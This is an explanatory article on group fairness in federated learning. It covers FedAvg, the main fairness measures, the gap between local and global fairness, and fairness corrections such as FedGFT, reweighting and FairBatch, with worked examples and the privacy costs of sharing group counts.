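# Group fairness in federated learning: how FairFed, FairBatch and other reweighting methods work, and what they reveal about clients' data

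## What is group fairness, and why is it hard when data stay with their owners?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many owners while each owner keeps its data. The owners, or clients, may be hospitals, banks or phones. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the trained copy, but not the records, to a central server, which combines the copies and sends the result back. Google has used federated learning for Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists proposals to use it for mining health records, discovering drugs and predicting financial risk in reinsurance.

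Group fairness means that a model treats demographic groups alike by some stated measure. For example, a bank might check whether its loan model approves creditworthy women as often as creditworthy men. Anyone with all the records can check this by counting. This is harder in a federation of banks, because each bank sees only its own customers' records and the server receives only models. Keeping the records separate is much of the reason for federating.

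### One round of FedAvg

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the name and gave the field its standard algorithm, FedAvg, short for federated averaging. Training runs in rounds. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, which for this purpose is a long list of numbers, the parameters θ. Each chosen client then adjusts the parameters by gradient descent, taking many small steps that lower the model's error (its loss) on that client's own examples. It may go through its data several times before it returns its version, θₖ. The server then takes an average:

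θ_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · θₖ

Client k's aggregation weight is nₖ/n, where nₖ is the number of examples it holds and n is the total across the clients in the round. If three hospitals have 8,000, 1,500 and 500 records, their weights are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and every parameter of the new model is 0.8 times the first hospital's value plus 0.15 times the second's plus 0.05 times the third's. The server then sends out the new model, and the next round begins. Avent and colleagues give 500 to 10,000 as the usual number of rounds when the clients are phones.

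Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can produce a good or bad model, depending on whether they started from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. In FedAvg, every client in a round starts from the same shared model.

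The weights make every example count equally, so large clients dominate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* that the shared model ends up fitting the clients with the most data. If the hospital with 8,000 records has an unusual mix of patients, the model is in effect trained on an unusual mix too. Clients' data usually differ in kind as well as in amount, and the degree of difference, called heterogeneity, causes most of the problems in this subject.

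### Three measures of group fairness

Suppose a model predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. Write Y = 1 for people who would in fact repay, and Ŷ = 1 for people whom the model approves. Y is the label and Ŷ the prediction. A is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups, here with A = 0 for women and A = 1 for men. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set three definitions side by side. Demographic parity, which some papers call statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

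Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equal opportunity looks only at the people who would repay. Their approval rate is the true positive rate, and it must be the same in both groups:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who would default, so that the false positive rates must match as well:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1

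The table gives invented results for 100 women and 100 men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 40 | 60 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 30 | 45 |
| Would default | 60 | 40 |
| Would default, and the model approves | 6 | 8 |
| Approval rate | 36% | 53% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% |

This model satisfies equal opportunity, since it approves 75% of the creditworthy applicants in each group. It fails equalized odds, because men who would default are twice as likely to get a loan as women who would default. It also fails demographic parity, because the two groups' overall approval rates differ by 17 percentage points. Researchers usually report the size of a gap rather than a pass or a fail. The equal opportunity difference (EOD) is one group's true positive rate minus the other's, here 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan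 and colleagues, 2021), which presents a fairness-aware way of averaging clients' models, subtracts the privileged group's rate from the disadvantaged group's, so a negative value means that the model does worse for the disadvantaged group.

Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on two grounds. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among the men and carelessly among the women, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. It would also rule out a perfect model, because approving exactly the people who would repay means approving 40% of these women and 60% of these men. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both permit the perfect model, but they treat the labels as correct. If the labels reflect past discrimination, as records of promotions or arrests may, a model that predicts them accurately can perpetuate it. In *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*,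 Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) consider demographic parity useful when the goal is equitable representation or a remedy for systemic bias.

A useful model can't always satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Suppose the model in the table had the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f for both groups, as equalized odds requires. It would approve a share 0.4t + 0.6f of the women and 0.6t + 0.4f of the men. These shares are equal, as demographic parity requires, only if t = f, which means that the model approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers and is useless.

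All three measures depend only on predictions, labels and sensitive attributes. Hardt and colleagues call measures with this property oblivious. If each of the three variables has two possible values, the rates in the table can be computed from eight counts, without knowing an applicant's income or address. In a federation, each client has its own eight counts, and no one has the counts for the whole population until someone adds up the clients' counts.

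### Fair at each client, unfair overall

Local fairness is a fairness measure computed on one client's data, and global fairness is the same measure computed on all clients' data together. A model can have no fairness gap at any client and still have one overall.

*Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a college whose two departments are the clients. Department A has 90 female and 10 male applicants and accepts 20% of each, so 18 women and 2 men. Department B has 10 female and 90 male applicants and accepts 80% of each, so 8 women and 72 men. Neither department has a gap between women and men, but across the college 26 of 100 women and 74 of 100 men get in. If all the applicants were qualified, the acceptance rates would also be true positive rates, and the global EOD would be −0.48 while the local EOD was zero in both departments.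 The gap arises because most of the women applied to the department with the lower acceptance rate. Whether that is unjust depends on why department A's rate is so much lower, which the counts don't show.

A model can also be fair overall but unfair at each client. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) gives an example in which two lenders have the same mix of men and women, and the model approves only men at the first and only women at the second. Men and women have the same overall approval rate, even though each lender discriminates completely. Wang and colleagues prove that a global gap of any size can occur with no local gap at any client, given some model and some division of the data, and that local gaps of any size can likewise occur with no global gap. Global and local fairness must coincide only when every client's data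 follow the same distribution.

Hamman and Dutta explain the difference in terms of information. They define global disparity as the number of bits that a prediction gives away about a person's sensitive attribute. Local disparity is the number of bits it gives away to someone who already knows which client the person belongs to. Each of these splits in two:

global disparity = unique + redundant

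local disparity = unique + masked

Unique disparity contributes to both local and global disparity, so removing it reduces both. Redundant disparity arises when knowing a person's client helps predict their sensitive attribute, as in the college example. In the paper's version, one client is 90% women, the other is 90% men, and the model rejects everyone at the first and approves everyone at the second. The local disparity is zero, while the global disparity is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. Masked disparity appears only when each client is examined separately, as with the two lenders.

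Real data mix all of these. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) reports results on three datasets when its method enforced only one kind of fairness. Enforcing local fairness cut the global disparity by 89.8% on Adult, a widely used set of US census records, but by only 20% on HM10000, a set of skin images. Enforcing global fairness cut the local disparity by 45% on Adult but raised it by 58% on ACSPublicCoverage, which comes from US census surveys. So enforcing one kind of fairness may remove most of the other disparity or may increase it, depending on the data. *FedFACT* (2025) describes the conflict as an intrinsic trade-off that heterogeneity imposes.

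Whether local or global fairness matters more depends on who is accountable for the model. Hamman and Dutta say local fairness matters because a bank will use the model on its own customers. Ezzeldin and colleagues treat global fairness as the end goal, and most methods in the field are designed for the same goal.

### Equal performance across clients is a different goal

Much of the federated literature uses the word "fairness" for something other than group fairness. Salazar and colleagues found 231 works with "federated" and a word such as "fair" or "bias" in the title, of which 48 dealt specifically with group fairness. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists seven notions of fairness, most of them about clients. Some concern which clients take part, and others concern how a client's reward should match its contribution or how long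 it waits for payment.

Group fairness is different from equal performance across clients, though the two are easily confused. A loan model that predicts well for large banks and badly for small ones performs unequally across clients. An algorithm called q-FFL evens out accuracy among clients by giving more weight to those with higher losses, but the resulting model may still treat women and men differently. For example, a model could be 90% accurate at every bank while all its mistakes are refusals of women who would have repaid.

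In their survey, Mukhtiar and colleagues define group fairness as equity among demographic groups of clients, which doesn't clearly separate clients from the people whose data they hold. The definition suits a federation of phones, where each client is more or less one person. It doesn't suit hospitals, because a hospital has patients from every group and isn't itself a member of any.

### What a correction needs to know

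Someone with all the data in one place can intervene before, during or after training to make a model fairer. Before training, they can change the data, for instance by raising the example weights (how much each example counts in the loss) of an under-represented subgroup. A subgroup here means the examples that share both a sensitive attribute value and a label, such as women who repaid. During training, they can add a penalty for unfairness to the loss, or adjust how often each subgroup appears in the batches of examples, as FairBatch does. After training, they can leave the model unchanged and set a separate approval threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues do. Federated learning adds another place to intervene, the server's averaging step, which is where FairFed works.

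All of these corrections require group statistics. Reweighting requires the size of each subgroup, a penalty requires the current gap, and thresholds require the distribution of the model's scores in each subgroup. Global fairness requires global statistics, which the server cannot get by averaging local gaps. In the college example, both local gaps are zero, so any average of them is zero, but the global gap is 48 points.

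Adding up counts does work. For the lending example, the calculation is:

global EOD = (creditworthy women approved, all clients) / (creditworthy women, all clients) − (creditworthy men approved, all clients) / (creditworthy men, all clients)

Each client contributes four numbers. Wang and colleagues prove that such summaries are enough to compute a broad class of fairness measures, including demographic parity and equal opportunity, so no record has to leave its owner. But anyone who sees a bank's four numbers learns how many creditworthy women and men it has among its customers and how well the model serves each group, and the bank may have joined a federation to keep that information private. *PrivFairFL* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2022) points out that mitigating bias requires the sensitive attribute values of all clients, while federated learning is supposed to protect privacy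 by giving nobody access to them.

The problem is harder when the sensitive attribute is missing altogether. Avent and colleagues mention medical image classifiers and personalised language models, whose developers may have no demographic information about anyone. Without that information, subgroups can't be counted even if the clients cooperate.

### Banks and phones

How much a client reveals by sending its counts depends on the kind of client. A cross-silo federation joins a few organisations, typically between 2 and 100 according to Avent and colleagues, each with many people's data. A cross-device federation joins phones or similar devices, possibly as many as ten billion, each usually with one person's data. Organisations are almost always reachable and can keep a record of what they did in the last round. A phone will probably take part in a training task only once, and 5% or more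 of the phones in a round will probably drop out before it ends.

A bank that reports 4,100 creditworthy women discloses a business figure, but a phone that reports one woman and no men discloses its owner's sex. The phone also can't measure fairness on its own data, because that requires comparing two groups. Pentyala and colleagues observe that much of the earlier work on group fairness avoided this situation by assuming clients such as banks, which have both women and men among their customers.

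Training on phones introduces other biases. Phones tend to train while charging, so whether day-shift or night-shift workers supply the updates can depend on the time of day. If the server keeps the first updates to arrive, it gives more weight to owners of fast new phones, who are likely to be richer. Avent and colleagues also warn that devices and people often don't match one to one, especially outside Western countries, so even the "one woman" message may be wrong.

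### Terms from privacy research

Leaving data with their owners does not by itself keep them private. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, describe a keyboard model in which every word of the vocabulary has its own parameter. Training changes only the parameters for words the user has typed, so the update reveals which words those are. Designers of defences usually assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious server may also tamper with the training.

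Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets a server compute the sum of clients' values without seeing any individual value. In its simplest form, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one of them adds to its value and the other subtracts. Say three clients have the counts 12, 30 and 8. The first and second agree on 41, the first and third on 17, and the second and third on 25. The first sends 12 + 41 + 17 = 70, the second sends 30 − 41 + 25 = 14, and the third sends 8 − 17 − 25 = −34. The server adds these up and gets 50, the correct total. The real protocol does its arithmetic within a fixed range, wrapping around like a clock, so that each message looks completely random. It can also remove the leftover masks when a client drops out.

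Secure aggregation is one kind of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn nothing beyond the result. Often the clients split their values into shares and a few servers do the computation. In one scheme that Pentyala and colleagues use as an illustration, a client picks three random-looking shares that add up to its number, again with wrap-around, and gives each of three servers a different pair. A single server can infer nothing about the number, but any two could reconstruct it together. The servers can add, multiply, divide and compare numbers shared this way without reconstructing them.

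Differential privacy is a guarantee about the result itself. An exact total can expose someone even if nobody sees its parts. If a federation publishes its count of women before and after one person joins, the difference is that person's sex. A differentially private procedure M adds random noise, so that one record changes the probability of any output only slightly:

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

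D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible outputs. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. When δ is zero, a single record can make any output at most about 1.11 times as likely if epsilon is 0.1, and about 2.72 times as likely if epsilon is 1. Some federated systems give a stronger guarantee that covers all of a client's data instead of one record. The noise can come from a trusted server, from each client before it sends anything, or from inside a secure computation. Gary Howarth of NIST, the US standards institute, who helped write its 2025 guidelines on differential privacy, notes that small groups tend to stand out in data and so may need more noise.

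## Is it enough for each client to debias its own data?

Local debiasing is the most private way to pursue group fairness in a federation. Each client corrects its own data or training, for example by reweighting its examples or adding a fairness penalty to its loss, and sends the server only a model, so nobody else learns how many women or men are in its data. This is enough when clients have about the same mix of groups and the shared model ends up fair at each of them. When the mixes differ, a gap between groups can remain that no client can see in its own data.

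### Three schemes

Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021), in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, compared three ways of training a fair classifier:

- **One-shot ensemble:** each client trains a fair classifier on its own data and sends it once. The final system averages the classifiers' predictions.
- **Local fair training with FedAvg:** each client uses a fair training method on its own data, and the server averages the models round after round.
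- **Pooled training:** someone with all the data trains one fair classifier.

The ensemble reveals the least, because each client shares only one finished model.

The theory concerns demographic parity in a simplified setting. All clients have the same amount of data, and a single number x, say a credit score, describes each person. The chance of repaying rises with x in the same way everywhere. The classifier may use the person's group. Data are unlimited, so no scheme can do better merely because it has a larger sample. In the ensemble, each client picks the most accurate classifier whose local gap stays within a limit that the client sets. Zeng and colleagues treat the FedAvg scheme as finding the classifier with the lowest overall error among those that meet every client's limit, which is true only under conditions that make FedAvg converge.

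Their first result is that the FedAvg scheme can reach a smaller gap than the ensemble. The proof assumes that each group makes up the same share of every client's data. In the two-client case, it also assumes that the most accurate classifier favours one group at one client and the other group at the other. Finally, when the clients set tight limits, the ensemble must still favour whichever group the uncorrected classifier favours overall. Under these conditions, the ensemble's gap cannot fall below some positive value, while the FedAvg scheme's gap can reach zero. With equal group shares, a single classifier's global gap is the average of its local gaps, so if all of those are zero, the global gap is too. An ensemble can still have a global gap because each client checks its classifier only on its own people, and that classifier then helps to decide about everyone else's.

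### A gap that two fair banks cannot close

The two clients in Zeng and colleagues' example can be thought of as banks, each with equal numbers of female and male applicants. An applicant with score x repays with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so the most accurate rule is to approve everyone with a score above 0. At the first bank, scores for both groups follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 70. At the second, the standard deviation is 1, and the mean is 3 for women and −1 for men.

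The first bank's rule approves half of each group, so the bank has nothing to correct. At the second bank, the same rule would approve 99.9% of women and 15.9% of men. The most accurate fair rule there has a threshold of 2 for women and −2 for men, and approves 84.1% of each. Each bank's classifier is now perfectly fair by that bank's own measurements. For each applicant, the ensemble picks one of the two classifiers at random and uses its decision.

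| Classifier | Applicants | Women approved | Men approved | Gap in points (from unrounded rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank's | First bank's | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| First bank's | Second bank's | 99.9% | 15.9% | 84.0 |
| Second bank's | First bank's | 48.9% | 51.1% | −2.3 |
| Second bank's | Second bank's | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 |
| Ensemble | All | 70.7% | 50.3% | 20.4 |

Zeng and colleagues put the lowest achievable gap at about 0.21, the 84-point gap divided by four. They leave out a small negative term, which would bring the figure to 0.204. Neither bank can do better by tightening its limit, because both local gaps are already zero. Yet if both banks used the second bank's classifier, the global gap would be about one point. The first bank had no reason to change its rule, which was harmless for its own customers, even though it was very unfair to the other bank's.

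The example is a borderline case of the theorem because the first bank's rule favours neither group, but direct calculation shows that the floor still exists. It also shows that repeated averaging has an advantage even with only two clients and unlimited data. Zeng and colleagues see this advantage as a new argument for small, cross-silo federations, where pooling a few clients' data usually adds little accuracy.

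### Where repeated averaging falls short

The second result compares the FedAvg scheme with pooled training when the clients' group shares differ. For some, but not all, such data, local fair training with FedAvg cannot reach a gap of zero, while pooled training always can. The proof uses an extreme case in which one client has only women and the other only men. Neither client can measure a gap, so the local fairness limits have no effect, and FedAvg produces the same classifier as it would without them.

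The two results therefore don't rank all three schemes in a single setting. FedAvg can match the zero gap of pooled training when group shares are equal, but Zeng and colleagues only conjecture that it still beats the ensemble when they are unequal. Their two-client simulations do show the full ranking, and the schemes differ more as the group shares diverge.

The theorems also compare only the smallest gap each scheme can reach, not the classifier's accuracy at that gap. In a simulation with three clients, the ensemble was more accurate than the FedAvg scheme. When Zeng and colleagues trained small neural networks, the ensemble also had the smaller gap on three of four datasets, the reverse of the theoretical order. One likely reason is that averaging the parameters of fair networks need not produce a fair network. The theory excludes this problem because it assumes that FedAvg finds the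 best classifier within the limits.

### How alike clients have to be

Most federations fall somewhere between identical clients and clients with one group each. Wang and colleagues prove a bound for these cases. If the shared model's local gap is at most α at every client, its global gap is at most α + β, where

β = maxₖ | (bₖ/dₖ) / (b/d) − 1 |

For demographic parity, bₖ and dₖ are the shares of women and men at client k, and b and d are their shares in the whole federation. So β is the largest proportional difference between one client's ratio of women to men and the overall ratio. For equal opportunity, the same formula applies only to creditworthy women and men.

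Suppose two banks of equal size have 52% and 48% women. Then β is about 0.08, so a model with no local gap has a global gap of at most 8 points. The bound is loose, since a direct calculation gives a maximum of 4 points. In the college example, where one department has nine women for every man, β is 8, so the bound is useless because no gap can exceed 1.

Local debiasing can work even when clients' data differ in some ways. If every client has the same ratio of women to men, β is zero for demographic parity, even if one bank's customers are much richer than another's. β doesn't depend on the model, so a federation can calculate it before training. But using β to check whether local debiasing is enough requires information about each client's mix of groups, which local debiasing was meant to keep private.

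The other term, α, depends on the worst client, so one bank that skips the correction can spoil the guarantee for all of them. It may also affect other banks' customers. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hongyan Chang and Reza Shokri found that a few biased clients can significantly harm group fairness because their bias enters the shared model's parameters.

### The same limit in bits

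Hamman and Dutta reach a similar condition by using partial information decomposition to split disparity into unique, redundant and masked parts. Perfect local fairness removes the unique and masked parts, so any remaining global disparity is redundant. Local fairness therefore guarantees global fairness if and only if the redundant part is zero.

Redundant disparity cannot exceed the number of bits we learn about a person's group from knowing only their client. In the earlier example of two clients with 90% and 10% women, this limit is 0.53 bits, and the model in that example reaches it. With 52% and 48% women, the limit is about 0.001 bits.

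Local fairness is also enough if the model approves the same proportion of people at every client, whatever the mix of groups. Hamman and Dutta note that enforcing this can reduce accuracy. It would, for instance, if one bank's customers were more likely to repay than another's.

They tested local debiasing on Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They split the records between two clients in three ways and trained with FedAvg, with and without a local penalty for differences between groups in the rate of positive predictions.

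| Split between the two clients | Local disparity in bits, without → with penalty | Global disparity in bits, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men spread evenly | 0.0359 → 0.0062 | 0.0359 → 0.0062 |
| Women concentrated at one client | 0.0014 → 0.0110 | 0.0431 → 0.0626 |
| Mostly high-earning men and low-earning women at one client, the rest at the other | 0.1761 → 0.0935 | 0.0317 → 0.0418 |

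With an even split, the penalty removed 83% of both disparities. In the other two cases it increased global disparity, and in the second it also increased local disparity, which had been close to zero. The theory explains why some global disparity remains in these cases but not why it grew. The results have no error bars, so the size of the increases is uncertain.

Better coordination can't remove every conflict. Hamman and Dutta calculate the highest accuracy any method could achieve under given limits on local and global disparity. On synthetic data with very uneven groups, a model with no disparity of either kind could be at most 64% accurate. Some later methods seek a compromise between the two kinds of fairness. *GLOCALFAIR* (2024) reduces both kinds of bias together. *LoGoFair* (2025) adjusts the model after training, and each client improves its local fairness using shared guidance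 about the global gap.

### Training against the global gap

If clients differ too much for local debiasing, they can share just enough to correct the global gap directly. Wang and colleagues show that this gap is a sum of one contribution per client:

Fₖ = aₖ/b − cₖ/d

global gap = | Σₖ wₖFₖ |

For demographic parity, aₖ is the fraction of client k's people who are women and approved, cₖ is the fraction who are men and approved, and wₖ is the client's share of all the data. In the college example, half of all applicants are women, so b and d are both 0.5. Department A accepts 18 women and 2 men out of 100 applicants, so F = 0.18/0.5 − 0.02/0.5 = 0.32. Department B accepts 8 women and 72 men, so F = −1.28. Each department has half the applicants, so the total is 0.16 − 0.64 = −0.48, which is the 48-point gap. Both departments' contributions are nonzero even though each department's local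 gap is zero.

Their method, FedGFT, adds a penalty for the global gap to the training loss. In each round:

1. Clients calculate Fₖ for the current model, and the server adds up the weighted values.
2. The server turns the total into one number, C, and sends it to the clients. If the penalty is the square of the gap, C is twice the signed total.
3. Each client trains to minimise Lₖ + λCFₖ, where Lₖ is its usual loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
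4. The server combines the models as usual.

In the college, C would be −0.96, so both departments could reduce their penalty by raising Fₖ. Either could do this by accepting more women and fewer men, which would close the global gap by creating local ones. Department A, with 90 women among its 100 applicants, could also do it by accepting more people of both sexes. Gradient descent doesn't work on yes-or-no decisions, so training uses the model's predicted probabilities instead.

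FedGFT works even when a client has only one group, where local debiasing fails. It requires a fairness measure whose denominators, b and d, depend only on the data. Demographic parity and equal opportunity qualify. Calibration, which compares how often approved women and approved men repay, does not qualify because the number of approved people changes with the model.

Wang and colleagues tested FedGFT with ten clients on Adult, COMPAS (records of criminal defendants) and CelebA (photographs of faces). The table gives demographic parity gaps in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs.

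| Dataset and clients | FedAvg | Local reweighting | FedGFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, very different clients | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Adult, similar clients | 4.7 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| COMPAS, very different clients | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| COMPAS, similar clients | 8.2 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| CelebA, very different clients | 14.7 | 13.7 | 8.1 |
| CelebA, similar clients | 13.6 | 13.8 | 6.4 |

FedGFT had the smallest gap in every row. It usually lowered accuracy by about a percentage point or less, though on CelebA with very different clients accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.9%. Local reweighting did slightly better than FedGFT on equal opportunity for CelebA, but on Adult with similar clients it raised the equal opportunity gap from 3.3 to 6.5 points, perhaps because balancing the groups in the data doesn't directly target true positive rates.

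Differences between clients' data can't explain most of FedGFT's lead over reweighting, because the lead is about as large when the clients are similar. Local and global fairness gaps should be nearly the same when clients are similar, so reweighting must have left much of the local gap in place. FedGFT probably leads mainly because its penalty is a stronger correction than reweighting. Comparing FedGFT with the same penalty applied locally would show how much the global statistics add, but Wang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include this.

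## How are reweighting and FairBatch carried over to many clients?

Local reweighting is one of the simplest fairness corrections, though it usually left larger gaps than FedGFT when Wang and colleagues compared them. Clients need only the number of people in each subgroup and don't have to change how they train. If they share these counts, they can also calculate weights that correct the global gap. FairBatch, a later method, adjusts the weights during training. In its federated version, FedFB, clients report in every round how the current model treats each group.

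### One weight per subgroup

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each training example this weight:

weight = (group size × label count) / (total × subgroup count)

If sex were unrelated to the label, a subgroup would have about (group size × label count) / (dataset size) members. The subgroup's weight is this expected number divided by the actual number. Suppose a lender has records of 2,000 past applicants, with a positive label for those who repaid.

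| Subgroup | People | Calculation | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, positive | 100 | 500 × 700 / (2,000 × 100) | 1.75 | 175 |
| Women, negative | 400 | 500 × 1,300 / (2,000 × 400) | 0.81 | 325 |
| Men, positive | 600 | 1,500 × 700 / (2,000 × 600) | 0.88 | 525 |
| Men, negative | 900 | 1,500 × 1,300 / (2,000 × 900) | 1.08 | 975 |

In the original records, 20% of women and 40% of men have positive labels. Weighting changes both shares to 35% without changing the size of each group or the total number of positive labels. During training, a mistake about a woman who repaid then adds twice as much to the loss as the same mistake about a man who repaid.

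Some training algorithms can't use weights, so Kamiran and Calders resample the data for them. In this example, they would draw 175 records at random, with repeats, from the 100 women with positive labels, and 325 from the 400 women with negative labels. Drawing a record more often has the same average effect as giving it a larger weight, and FairBatch also relies on this.

The lender needs to know applicants' sex only during training. Deleting the sex column doesn't reliably remove the gap, because other columns may be correlated with sex. Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect.

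The number of weights depends on the number of subgroups, not the size of the dataset. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives the number as 2^(k+1) for k sensitive attributes with two values each and a yes-or-no label. That makes four weights for sex alone and eight for sex and race. A federation can therefore agree on all the weights by exchanging a few numbers.

Balanced training data don't guarantee a fair model, and Kamiran and Calders argue only that a classifier trained on such data is likely to discriminate less. In their experiments, two of their other techniques stood out for reducing discrimination with little loss of accuracy. One changes the labels of some borderline cases, and the other duplicates or removes borderline cases. Reweighting equalises the groups' rates of positive labels, which is closest to demographic parity, but it doesn't directly equalise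 true positive rates. It may also change accuracy (*Reweighting is not Harmless*, 2026).

### Local weights and global weights

*Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning* (Abay, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adapts reweighting to federations in two ways. In the local version, each client calculates weights from its own counts and sends only its model. In the global version, clients share their counts and all use the same weights.

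The two versions can give very different results. Suppose the 2,000 applicants are customers of two banks:

| | Women, positive | Women, negative | Men, positive | Men, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 40 | 360 | 60 | 540 |
| Second bank | 60 | 40 | 540 | 360 |

At the first bank, 10% of women and 10% of men have positive labels. At the second, 60% of each do. Every local weight is therefore 1, so local reweighting changes nothing, even though the overall rates are still 20% for women and 40% for men. Global reweighting uses the weights from the first table and balances the combined data, but it unbalances each bank's own data. In the weighted records, 19% of women and 8% of men have positive labels at the first bank, and 76% of women and 55% of men do at the second.

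The global version adds one exchange before training:

1. Each client counts its examples in every subgroup and adds random noise to each count.
2. The server adds up the noisy counts and calculates one weight per subgroup.
3. The server sends the weights to the clients, which attach them to their examples.
4. The clients and server train as usual, with FedAvg or another standard method.

The noise makes the counts differentially private, and the clients can choose how strong that privacy is. It doesn't protect the models that clients send later. Abay and colleagues, who had companies rather than phones in mind as clients, also note that the global version doesn't suit federations that clients join or leave during training, because the correct weights then change.

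### How well fixed weights worked

Abay and colleagues trained logistic regression models on Adult, divided among eight clients, and on COMPAS, divided among five. They first gave every client a similar mix of people. On Adult, local reweighting brought all four fairness measures into the range they considered acceptable, for both sex and race, with little change in accuracy. On COMPAS, it did so for most of the measures. We would expect these results from the theory of local debiasing when clients are alike.

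On Adult, a local penalty for unfairness improved three of the four measures but didn't bring them into the acceptable range. Stronger penalties sharply reduced the F1 score, which measures how well a model identifies positive cases.

Local reweighting had a large effect even when only two of the eight Adult clients, or one of the five COMPAS clients, used it. Abay and colleagues conclude that not every client has to cooperate. Chang and Shokri's finding about biased clients is evidence against this, so a federation shouldn't rely on a minority of careful clients to make the shared model fair.

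In another test, two clients had 3,735 Adult records each and opposite mixes of the two groups. With an 85–15 or 99–1 split, local reweighting still brought most measures into the acceptable range. With a 100–0 split it did almost nothing, because the formula gives everyone a weight of 1 at a client with only one group. Wang and colleagues' bound allows a much worse result than the one seen at 99–1, since β is 98 there.

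Abay and colleagues repeated each experiment only three times, and some of their measures were unstable. With the 85–15 split by sex, the ratio of the two groups' positive prediction rates averaged 0.84, which counts as acceptable, but its standard deviation was 0.55. They therefore advise against using this ratio in federated learning.

The table shows how global reweighting performed on the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute and different amounts of noise in the counts. The values are averages and standard deviations, and zero means fair.

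| Epsilon | Difference in positive prediction rates | EOD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| 1.0 | −0.04 ± 0.01 | −0.02 ± 0.09 |
| 0.8 | −0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.26 |
| 0.2 | −0.05 ± 0.05 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.20 ± 0.17 |

Abay and colleagues conclude that the method works with epsilon as low as 0.4, partly because the F1 score drops when epsilon is lower. The fairness results don't support such a precise limit. The average EOD was worse at 0.4 than at 0.2, where the noise was stronger, and the spread at 0.4 was larger than any difference between the rows.

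The usual way to make a count differentially private is to add noise of typical size 1/epsilon, which is 2.5 people at an epsilon of 0.4 and 100 at 0.01. Each client had 4,884 records, so an error of two or three people would hardly change the weights. If Abay and colleagues used this kind of noise, the instability at 0.4 probably had another cause, such as differences between training runs. Their results suggest that organisations with thousands of records can add moderate noise to their counts without ruining the correction.

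### FairBatch: weights that change during training

Kamiran and Calders's weights depend only on the data, so they stay the same even if the trained model turns out to be unfair. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) measures the model's unfairness during training and adjusts the weights in response. It is designed for data held in one place.

Machine-learning models usually train on small random batches of examples. If some examples appear in the batches more often, training in effect minimises a weighted loss. FairBatch uses this to solve two problems together. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the best model for the current sampling rates. The outer problem is to find the sampling rates that give the smallest fairness gap.

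For equal opportunity, write L(women, 1) for the average loss on women with positive labels, L(men, 1) for the same average among men, and L(all, 0) for the average loss on everyone with a negative label. P is the share of all examples with positive labels. The sampling rate λ, which has nothing to do with the λ in FedGFT, is the probability that a draw comes from the women with positive labels. The two problems are:

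- **Outer:** choose λ to minimise | L(women, 1) − L(men, 1) |
- **Inner:** choose the model to minimise λ · L(women, 1) + (P − λ) · L(men, 1) + (1 − P) · L(all, 0)

Differences between the subgroup losses serve as a proxy for unfairness. If the loss counted mistakes, L(women, 1) would be the fraction of creditworthy women whom the model refuses, or 1 minus their true positive rate. A model with equal losses across groups would then satisfy equal opportunity exactly. But training uses a smooth loss, which also depends on how confident the model is, so two groups can have the same loss and somewhat different true positive rates.

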